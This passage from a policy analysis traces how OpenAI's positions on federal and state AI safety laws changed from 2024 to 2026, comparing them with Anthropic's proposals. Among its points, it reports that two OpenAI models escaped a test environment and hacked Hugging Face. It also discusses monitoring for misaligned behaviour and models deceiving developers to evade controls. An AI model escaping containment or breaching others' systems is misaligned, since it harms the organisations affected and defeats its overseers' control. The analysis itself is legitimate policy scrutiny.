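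In a 15 July post on OpenAI's website, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) repeated the call for audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protection. He was vaguer about compulsory testing, writing that the federal government should "lead" the testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should think carefully about CAISI's role in it.

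The July post also shows a practical reason for wanting federal rules. The Trump administration was already testing models' hacking abilities while still working out the standards, timelines and procedures. Lehane called this understandable but asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach", so that companies could get new models to government agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure. A company in that position stands to gain from a binding procedure with a timetable, even if it would prefer no testing at all.

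Lehane called the draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan a "productive step forward". On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models whose duties depend on the developer's size (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Six days later Altman met lawmakers and told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026).

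### What did the September post add?

In the post of 9 September, Lehane referred Congress to the blueprint and added several requests. One was a legal duty to monitor models for misalignment. In June, OpenAI had wanted developers to evaluate this risk and outside assessors to look at their monitoring practices. Lehane now wrote that developers "should be required to monitor for these misaligned behaviors" and to show that their safeguards work. Unlike a test, monitoring continues while an agent works, sometimes for days and with access to powerful tools, so it can catch behavior that never appeared in testing.

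Lehane also proposed requiring a developer to promptly notify another organization in writing if, during development or evaluation, the developer's model got past that organization's security controls without permission and "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI had already advocated such a rule in California. Lehane's proposal would fill part of the gap in the June blueprint because it covers unreleased models.

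The proposed notice rule is narrow. It would not cover a failed break-in or a model that escaped into another part of the developer's own network. It would probably not cover agents that used public websites for unapproved communications, unless they also got past a site's security. The notice would go to the affected organization, which could then repair the damage, but the government and the public might never hear of the incident. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones should count.

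His most far-reaching idea was that governments should "establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He wanted developers to slow the growth of capabilities if they could not otherwise meet a safety bar. He also wanted such standards to become international.

It is unclear whether Lehane wanted Congress to write these standards into law. He left them out of his summary of the federal framework, and elsewhere in the post he discussed them as a matter for industry and international agreement. He also did not propose that anyone have the power to make a developer stop, and he did not withdraw the June position that CAISI should be unable to block a release. OpenAI promised to slow or stop its own work when it could not make a system safe enough, but the company would decide for itself whether a system was safe enough.

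Finally, Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He named no federal bill, but wrote that OpenAI expected to support imperfect legislation if it "materially raises the safety bar." That standard could justify backing a strong bill with flaws or a weak bill that has the votes. Five days later, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the talks might let the industry police itself.

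The Next Web made OpenAI's request look stricter than it was by including "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" in its list of the company's demands. In the post, Lehane mentioned such a gate only as one of OpenAI's own safeguards for its Astra model, which had to undergo an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Lehane did not ask Congress to impose the gate on anyone. The other items on the list match requests in the post, but the list leaves out national preparedness and the shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement.

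### Who would have to follow the rules?

Lehane wanted the requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems" and to exempt startups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier. The requirements would also be proportionate to a model's capabilities and risks.

Developers with more resources usually have more capable models, but a small company might find a cheaper way to train a model that is as good at hacking as the best ones. A rule based only on capability would cover that company, while a rule for well-resourced laboratories might not. Lehane did not say which criterion should take priority. His stated reason for government regulation, that dangerous abilities will spread beyond a few laboratories, supports using capability.

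The same problem arises with open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own computers. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. He also said they help with cybersecurity and suit organizations that must keep data on their own machines. He believes America needs both open and closed models.

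That is an argument against rules that single out open models. It does not exempt an open model with frontier capabilities, and Lehane warned that open models would increasingly approach the frontier. Some of OpenAI's proposals would suit such a model badly, because a developer cannot monitor copies that run outside its own servers. Evaluation before release would matter more, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Lehane did not explain how the rules should handle these problems.

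### Would a joint slowdown break antitrust law?

Within days of the post, the discussion turned to slowing AI development. According to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026), OpenAI asked members of Congress whether rival companies could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown without breaking antitrust law. An agreement to slow down goes much further than the blueprint's request for legal certainty on sharing safety information, and is legally riskier.

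US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they offer customers. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat this as an agreement between rivals to withhold better products, even if both were worried about safety. Each company is normally free to delay its own model independently, since the legal risk comes from the agreement.

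Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate safely. On 12 September, Altman backed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", but two days later he wrote on X that OpenAI would not wait for permission. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but saw no need for a new law or an antitrust exemption before OpenAI started work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* that Altman distinguished pacing from stopping.

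Altman also wrote that companies' older safety policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models and neglected what happens during development. He said OpenAI now prepares an "explicit safety case" before any training run that it expects to increase capabilities significantly. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The federal evaluation in the blueprint would come later, before public release. Altman hoped for shared industry standards but did not ask Congress to require safety cases.

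Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported on 19 September that plaintiffs had sued the four companies, accusing them of coordinating a slowdown that made their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's bid for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

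Binding federal rules on when to slow down could avoid much of this problem. They would be legally safer than a private pact because companies that each obey the same statute have not made a deal with one another. But OpenAI's blueprint contained no such rule, so Congress could have enacted all of it and still left the companies unsure whether they could legally slow down together.

### The endorsement of 15 September

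Six days after the post, at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, Lehane supported the provision in the FRONTIER Act that would require outside reviews of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The Chinese business news service 新浪财经 (Sina Finance), in *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026), reported that Lehane had told the sponsors OpenAI could support the bill's system of independent verification organizations.

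In June, OpenAI asked for compulsory yearly audits and periodic assessments by certified outside organizations, and Lehane repeated the request for audits in July. In September, the company for the first time supported a mandate in a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act. Lehane endorsed only the provision on outside reviews, not the whole bill.

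## How did OpenAI's position on state AI laws change?

OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, asked for a way around another in 2025, and endorsed four California bills in a single post in September 2026. It preferred federal rules the whole time, but it changed its position on what states should do until Congress passed some.

### SB 1047 and the letter of August 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill that followed a year later, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits.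 It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen compliance.

Much of this resembled the licensing scheme that Altman had proposed to the US Senate in 2023, but OpenAI opposed the bill. It explained why in a letter to Wiener on 21 August (OpenAI, 2024).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, objected mainly to a state writing the rules. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's efforts. He also thought that federal policies would do more than a "patchwork of state laws" to keep America ahead of China. He warned that the bill would drive engineers out of California, though he gave no evidence that any planned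 to leave.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim is mostly fair. Kwon objected to having California's attorney general and a state board enforce the bill, but because they were state bodies. He did not argue that the audits or shutdown mechanism were unworkable, and he wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the provisions.

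Kwon's case would have been stronger if Congress had been about to impose similar duties. He listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one backed the US AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources and one promoted AI education. None would have required developers to take the precautions in SB 1047. He left the states narrower tasks, such as addressing deepfakes and hiring bias and helping to build data centers and power plants.

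Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to the California State Senate.

### Did OpenAI fight SB 53 or support it?

In 2025 OpenAI still argued publicly against separate state rules. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws showed "how seriously Congress is taking this issue", and that OpenAI would take direction from Congress. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, wrote that this strongly suggested the company favored the moratorium. The evidence is only suggestive, because Lehane endorsed a "strong, national approach", not the moratorium itself.

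Wiener, meanwhile, had returned with SB 53, a much weaker bill. In its final form it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, have the most duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the main ones are these:

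- Large developers publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through expert-level help with a biological weapon.
- When they release a new model, they publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.
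- They send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.
- All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law.

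A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not set a safety level that models must reach, and nobody can use it to stop a release. The committee called the approach "very light-touch".

Legislators weakened the bill to answer objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold above $100 million. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. That last change became important a year later.

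While the bill was pending, OpenAI made a request that would have changed its effect much more. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) urged Newsom on 11 August to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or say he opposed any bill.

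OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code and had committed to evaluations with CAISI. The next day, OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the letter, warning that a patchwork of state laws drawn from about 1,000 bills "could slow innovation without improving safety".

Lehane presented the proposal as a way to avoid duplication, arguing that a state cannot do testing that requires sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a fair point about testing, but SB 53 did not require California to test anything. It mainly required companies to publish what they were doing and keep to it. Signing the EU code would not have achieved the same result because, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out, the code requires companies to write safety frameworks but not to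 publish them in full. A federal agreement might have achieved even less, since Lehane did not specify what it had to contain.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the company's stance "very disingenuous" because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. According to Transformer, he suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". His criticism had some basis at the time, since OpenAI's main federal proposal was still the voluntary partnership of March 2025. Its blueprint for binding rules came ten months after his comments.

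Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that the company "has supported" the law. The Next Web contradicted this in its headline, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

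The official records do not fully support either version. The Senate Rules Committee listed more than 40 supporters and eight opponents as of 9 September 2025, and OpenAI was in neither group. This is weak evidence by itself, since the list also omits Anthropic, which the Assembly committee named as a supporter. But press reports from the time are consistent with it. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* relayed a Politico report that OpenAI did not publicly oppose it either.

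OpenAI may have pushed harder in private. Transformer reported that the industry was complaining mostly in Wiener's office. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill and of using a subpoena in an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate him. Calvin said in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) that he spoke out partly because Lehane had since said OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53.

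Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). OpenAI did not get the exemption Lehane had asked for. The closest provision, in the rules on incident reporting, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions. Even so, the company told reporters that it was "pleased" and that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

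OpenAI therefore sought an exemption from SB 53 while it was a bill and accepted the law after Newsom signed it. Lehane's claim that OpenAI "supported" SB 53 is accurate only from that point. "Fought" is a reasonable description of a request that would have freed OpenAI from most of the law, but it wrongly suggests that the company openly opposed SB 53, as it had SB 1047.

### New York and two bills in Illinois

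Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. In his July 2026 post on state laws, Lehane credited New York with showing that other states could adopt California's approach, in which developers disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents. He later listed the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but did not say when that support began. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company had "successfully influenced" both the California and New York laws. OpenAI did not get its main request, at least in California.

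OpenAI backed two very different bills in Illinois in 2026. The first, SB 3444, would have limited when people could sue AI developers over "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists three kinds: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

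To get this protection, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Suppose a company carelessly overlooked a flaw in its safeguards, and an attacker exploited it to kill hundreds of people. Victims can win an ordinary negligence case by proving that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, the company could have escaped liability as long as it had published its reports and had not been reckless.

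OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said in April that approaches like the bill's focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems". The reporting condition might help with that, but the liability shield works against it, because a company that doesn't have to pay for a disaster has less reason to spend money preventing one. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The bill would have stopped applying if Congress passed an overlapping law.

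The second Illinois bill, SB 315, covers what developers must do before any harm occurs. According to Lehane, it follows the California model and adds independent verification of key disclosures. California's legislators had removed that kind of outside check from SB 53. SB 315 requires disclosure, whereas SB 3444 made publishing safety reports a condition of legal protection.

A state could adopt both bills, since one governs precautions and the other covers liability after a disaster. But they suggest different priorities. By June, OpenAI was using SB 315 as a model for federal law and had written that such a law should not provide "blanket safe harbors". SB 3444 offered a conditional safe harbor, which did not flatly contradict that position. Still, Lehane did not mention SB 3444 in July or September when he listed the state laws OpenAI supported.

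### Why did OpenAI start to favor similar state laws?

Lehane gave the fullest explanation of what states should do under reverse federalism in the July post. He said their laws should share three essential elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

He also wanted states to add little else. He acknowledged that legislators often need extra provisions to win votes, but warned that "policy creep" would produce laws that regulators struggle to enforce and that divert developers' resources from safety. He thought states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts could do both better.

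Reverse federalism keeps much of Kwon's 2024 argument. Kwon had wanted the federal government to regulate catastrophic risks and states to work on other problems. Lehane now accepted state laws on catastrophic risks, provided that they dealt with disclosure, reporting and audits and that every state had roughly the same requirements. A company can comply with several such laws fairly easily, because one safety framework may satisfy them all.

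The approach also helps OpenAI in Washington. Lehane argued that Congress would find it easier to agree on a federal law if large states had already aligned their own laws.

A strategy that depends on many legislatures passing similar bills needs people who know those legislatures. OpenAI had already hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in the year to August 2025, according to a Politico report that Transformer cited. In September 2026, Curi reported three more hires for state policy, this time from both parties:

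- Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York and served in the Obama administration, took charge of the Northeast. She is a daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate.
- Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of the Georgia House and then for Meta, took the Southeast.
- Thomas MacLellan, who had worked for several cybersecurity companies and the National Governors Association, took on state cyber defense policy.

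### The request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, five weeks after Lehane warned states against policy creep, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to expand SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the request a "surprising 180". Constantin reported that no other major AI lab had asked for changes to the law.

The immediate reason was that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California law did not require OpenAI to report it. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily.

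The gap comes from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. The definition covers four cases: someone gains access to a model's weights and this leads to death or injury; a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm; a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers and steals data may not fit any of these if nobody is injured and the damage is limited. Legislators added some of the wording about actual harm in 2025, when they amended the bill to answer objections.

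OpenAI asked for two changes. The first would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second would strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development to keep models from circumventing the developer's own controls.

These would be real burdens. OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But the definition of a serious incident is narrow, and it might not cover a model that damaged only its developer's systems or disrupted a public service without affecting confidential data.

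The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, which left legislators little time to act. On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress for a related measure, the notice rule for break-ins.

The request also exposed a weakness in reverse federalism. When states have uniform laws and one turns out to have a gap, the first state to fix it breaks the uniformity. Lehane seems to have accepted this by September, when he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts.

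### The four California bills of September 2026

In the same post, Lehane endorsed SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and AB 1864. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past, without specifying which, and wrote that it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". That reason fits the bills on independent assessment and biological threats much better than it fits SB 1119, which protects children who use chatbots.

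All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsements could affect only Newsom's decision to sign. They are very unlikely to have affected his decision on SB 813 and AB 1405. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* noted that OpenAI announced its support for those two within hours of the signing, whereas Anthropic had endorsed both the month before.

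Newsom signed all four:

- **SB 813**, signed on 9 September, sets up a system of independent verification organizations that can assess AI models. It sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.
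- **AB 1405**, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reported.
- **SB 1119**, signed on 10 September, requires chatbot companies to protect young users. It is better known as Adam's Law.
- **AB 1864**, signed on 30 September according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), applies to companies that make synthetic DNA or the machines that produce it. They must follow a federal screening framework from September 2024 and publicly attest that they do. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 for each day of a violation.

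Of these, only SB 1119 imposes substantial duties on OpenAI. Under SB 813, AI developers can choose whether to use the verification organizations. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and AB 1864 regulates the biotechnology industry. OpenAI could support those three with little direct burden to itself, though SB 813 and AB 1405 may matter more if a later law requires audits or assessments.

SB 813 also fits poorly with Lehane's July position that highly technical reviews should be left to federal experts. He addressed this in September, saying that he still preferred a federal requirement, with consistent standards for assessors and for access to sensitive information, but thought California could help establish the rules in the meantime.

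### What did OpenAI concede and obtain in Adam's Law?

SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. It was one of 13 children's online safety bills Newsom enacted that week, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

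Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, negotiated with the bill's three authors, Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". A person familiar with the talks described moments of "intense negotiation" but could not disclose the most contentious points. Readers therefore have to infer OpenAI's concessions and gains from the law and the company's public statements.

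The law requires companies to determine users' ages, assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and refer users in crisis to mental health services. If a child makes a credible threat of imminent self-harm, the company must notify a parent. Companies must also undergo independent audits, and the findings go to the attorney general.

A company is liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, which include encouragement of self-harm, sexually explicit material, romantic role-play and excessive flattery. Families can sue over some violations without waiting for the attorney general. This right was probably the most significant concession for OpenAI, which was already facing a lawsuit over Raine's death.

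In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) "strongly" supported the bill. It listed the provisions it liked, including age checks, risk assessments, audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising, but not the families' right to sue. OpenAI already offered some of what the law requires, such as parental controls and stronger default protections for teenagers, so those parts would cost it less than the outside audits and the new liability.

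In return, OpenAI kept its access to teenage users. During the talks, OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT differs from social media because it has no endless feed, and that most teenagers use ChatGPT for specific projects. In the letter, O'Leary praised the bill for recognizing that "AI is not social media" and for preserving educational features for users aged 13 to 17.

The rules on memory look like a compromise. ChatGPT can retain information from earlier conversations, which makes it a more useful tutor but could deepen a lonely teenager's attachment to it. O'Leary called memory "integral" to a safe service for teenagers because it helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns over time. The law limits persistent memory by default, and only a parent can change the setting. O'Leary was satisfied that legislators had tried to preserve "responsible uses of memory", but wrote that there would be opportunities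 to "improve key provisions" during the implementation period.

Anthropic negotiated a full exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18, according to Forlini. OpenAI could not do the same because it had built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

Adam's Law could also outlast SB 53, because OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety but not on youth protection.

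## How much did OpenAI's demands change?

Between March 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI went from asking for a voluntary partnership to asking for binding duties, but it never wanted the government to be able to stop a release. The table compares Lehane's (2025) submission to the White House, OpenAI's June blueprint, and Lehane's 9 September post.

| | March 2025 submission | June 2026 blueprint | September 2026 post |
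|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or mandatory | "Purely voluntary and optional" | Mandatory, with government testing phased in later | Mandatory, and Congress should act before it adjourns |
| Preemption | Yes, of state rules on frontier model security, for companies that take part | Yes, of state laws on the same frontier safety risks, once the federal framework is in place | No mention; Congress would "codify" a baseline set by the states |
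| Liability | Protection for companies that take part | Accountability for severe harms and no "blanket safe harbors" | No mention |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly compliance audits, plus periodic independent assessments | Independent assessments, as in the blueprint |
| Pre-release evaluation | Optional testing on federal premises | Compulsory CAISI evaluation once the office is ready | Common testing requirements, as in the blueprint |
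| Blocking power | None | None; CAISI could only recommend changes | None; governments would set safety bars for slowing or stopping, with no named enforcer |
| Who is covered | Any American AI company that volunteers, including startups | The most capable models and large developers, without definitions | A "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and no startups or small developers |
| Main reason given | Competition with China | Severe risks, and AI that speeds up AI development | AI that speeds up AI development, and institutions that cannot keep pace |

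### Which demands reversed?

The clearest reversals are from voluntary to mandatory and from legal protection to accountability for severe harms.

OpenAI's main reason for its demands also changed. In 2025 Lehane described a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake America by 2030, and counted state AI laws among China's strategic advantages. In the September 2026 post he did not name China. He still wanted American leadership in AI, but argued that a technical lead would matter little if people did not trust the technology enough to adopt it. His focus had moved from the burden rules place on developers to their effect on demand. Both arguments could be true, since a rule can slow a company down and also reassure its customers, but Lehane did not estimate the size of either effect.

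OpenAI's demands for evaluations and audits grew gradually. In 2025, Lehane already wanted federal agencies to test models, but companies could decline. In 2026, OpenAI wanted that testing to eventually become mandatory. It also called for yearly outside audits, which it had not asked for before. In September, Lehane endorsed the outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act and the independent audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature.

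The narrower coverage is probably a smaller change than it looks. OpenAI offered the 2025 partnership to everyone because it consisted mostly of benefits. When a program consists of duties, the question becomes whom to exempt.

OpenAI's position on blocking power did not change, and it kept asking for preemption until at least June. The June request was broader than the 2025 one in one respect. In 2025, Lehane asked for relief from state rules only for companies that joined the partnership, while the June blueprint would have Congress override those rules for every developer. OpenAI also offered more in return, moving from participation in a program to a set of legal duties.

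### Did OpenAI drop preemption in September?

In September Lehane wrote that states could create a "de facto national baseline that Congress can ultimately codify". Codifying the state standards would write their content into federal law without settling what happens to the state laws. Congress could treat the federal version as a minimum and let California go further, or make it the only law on the subject.

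Lehane probably still wanted federal preemption of state laws. He referred Congress to the June blueprint, which includes preemption, and withdrew nothing in it. In July he had also praised the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which includes preemption too. He called the approach reverse federalism, a term that in June had described a process ending in preemption. He also asked states to fill the vacuum "until Congress acts", which suggests a smaller role for them afterward.

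It is harder to tell how much OpenAI would give up to get preemption. Lehane was willing to back imperfect bills, which might include a safety law that left state laws alone. He may also have left preemption out of his post out of tact, because the post endorsed four state bills, but this is a guess. The best test would be OpenAI's response to a federal bill that imposed strong duties and overrode no state laws.

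### One failed test under four proposals

Suppose a large American developer has built a model that can break into well-defended hospital and power company networks without a person guiding each step. The developer has trained it to refuse such requests, but skilled testers get past the refusals within a day. The developer still wants to release the model next month.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has already reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety framework, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September.

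No government cleared that release, because neither the United States nor the European Union requires clearance. The Next Web (2026) reported that the American review was voluntary and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decided, through a classified process, which models it covered. The European Commission can demand access to a model if its documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. The only binding classification was therefore OpenAI's own. The imagined model has both the dangerous ability and weak safeguards. Astra is not an example of a failed test, because a dangerous model can still have safeguards that work.

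Under OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, the developer would learn of the failure from its own tests. Federal officials would learn of it only if the company had joined the partnership and chosen to share the model or the results, and they would have to protect whatever it told them. The hospitals would probably hear nothing. Only the developer could stop the release, and it would face no penalty for going ahead. A state law like SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, could have barred the release, but a company in the partnership would be exempt from such laws.

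Under OpenAI's **June 2026** demands, CAISI, if it is ready, would find that the refusals fail and recommend, for example, releasing the model only to vetted security firms. The developer could ignore the recommendation but would have to publish the finding and its response, so the hospitals would learn of the danger. OpenAI did not say whether they would learn before or after the release. If CAISI is not ready or runs out of time, outsiders would depend on the developer's own report, which the developer could redact.

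A developer that hid the finding would face a penalty under the blueprint. It is less clear what would happen to one that disclosed the finding and released the model anyway. OpenAI wanted developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards", and a regulator could argue that refusals that fail within a day are not appropriate. The developer would reply that it had explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. If criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital, the victims could presumably sue.

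**September 2026.** Lehane's additions would change little in this case. The developer would have to notify a real hospital promptly in writing if the model had broken into its protected systems during testing, but would owe no notice if the testers had used a copy of the network. The duty to monitor for misalignment mainly concerns models that overstep their instructions, while the danger here is a model that follows a criminal's instructions. A shared safety standard for hacking abilities could matter more, but Lehane didn't say who would enforce it or propose a penalty for ignoring it.

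On 10 June, eight days after the date on OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. The law it proposes would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

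More people would learn of the failed test than under OpenAI's proposals. The developer would publish a summary of its results when it released the model. An independent evaluator with access to the model and an unredacted risk report would publish a review and could openly disagree with the developer about the level of risk. A government agency could read both.

Anthropic then offered Congress several ways to "block or deter" unsafe models. Under one, the agency could act if the developer or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Other penalties for offenses such as skipping an evaluation would increase with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue.

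Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, but taken literally, the remedies Anthropic listed would mostly come after release. The ban covers "further" models, and the developer would not have to wait for the evaluator's review before releasing the current one. The agency could punish the release of the hospital-hacking model, restrict its use and delay its successor, but might not be able to prevent the first release. Congress could easily draft a stricter version.

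Anthropic also suggested that the agency might have to ask a court for every remedy, with temporary orders in cases of imminent catastrophe, and might not be allowed to rely on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, if the developer and a lenient evaluator both called the model safe, the agency could object that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, but it could not overrule their conclusion. To keep companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

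The two companies are therefore closer on blocking power than a summary of their positions suggests, although Anthropic accepts that the government should have some and OpenAI does not. They are further apart on preemption. OpenAI wanted Congress to override state safety laws once there was a federal framework. Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework, and even then it would preserve lawsuits under state law. In June, Axios judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, but by September a Senate draft included a power to block unsafe models.

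### Could Congress make the blueprint work?

In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan examined what Congress would need to carry out each provision of OpenAI's blueprint. She concluded that the duties OpenAI lists have to be put in place in sequence. Developers cannot undergo the evaluations and audits until there are tests, definitions and qualified assessors, most of which do not exist.

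OpenAI never defined "severe risk," for example, though the duty to evaluate models, the protection for whistleblowers and the rule on liability all rest on some notion of severe risk or harm. The developer in the hospital example could argue that a break-in at one hospital, however serious, does not qualify. Khan's precedent is a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

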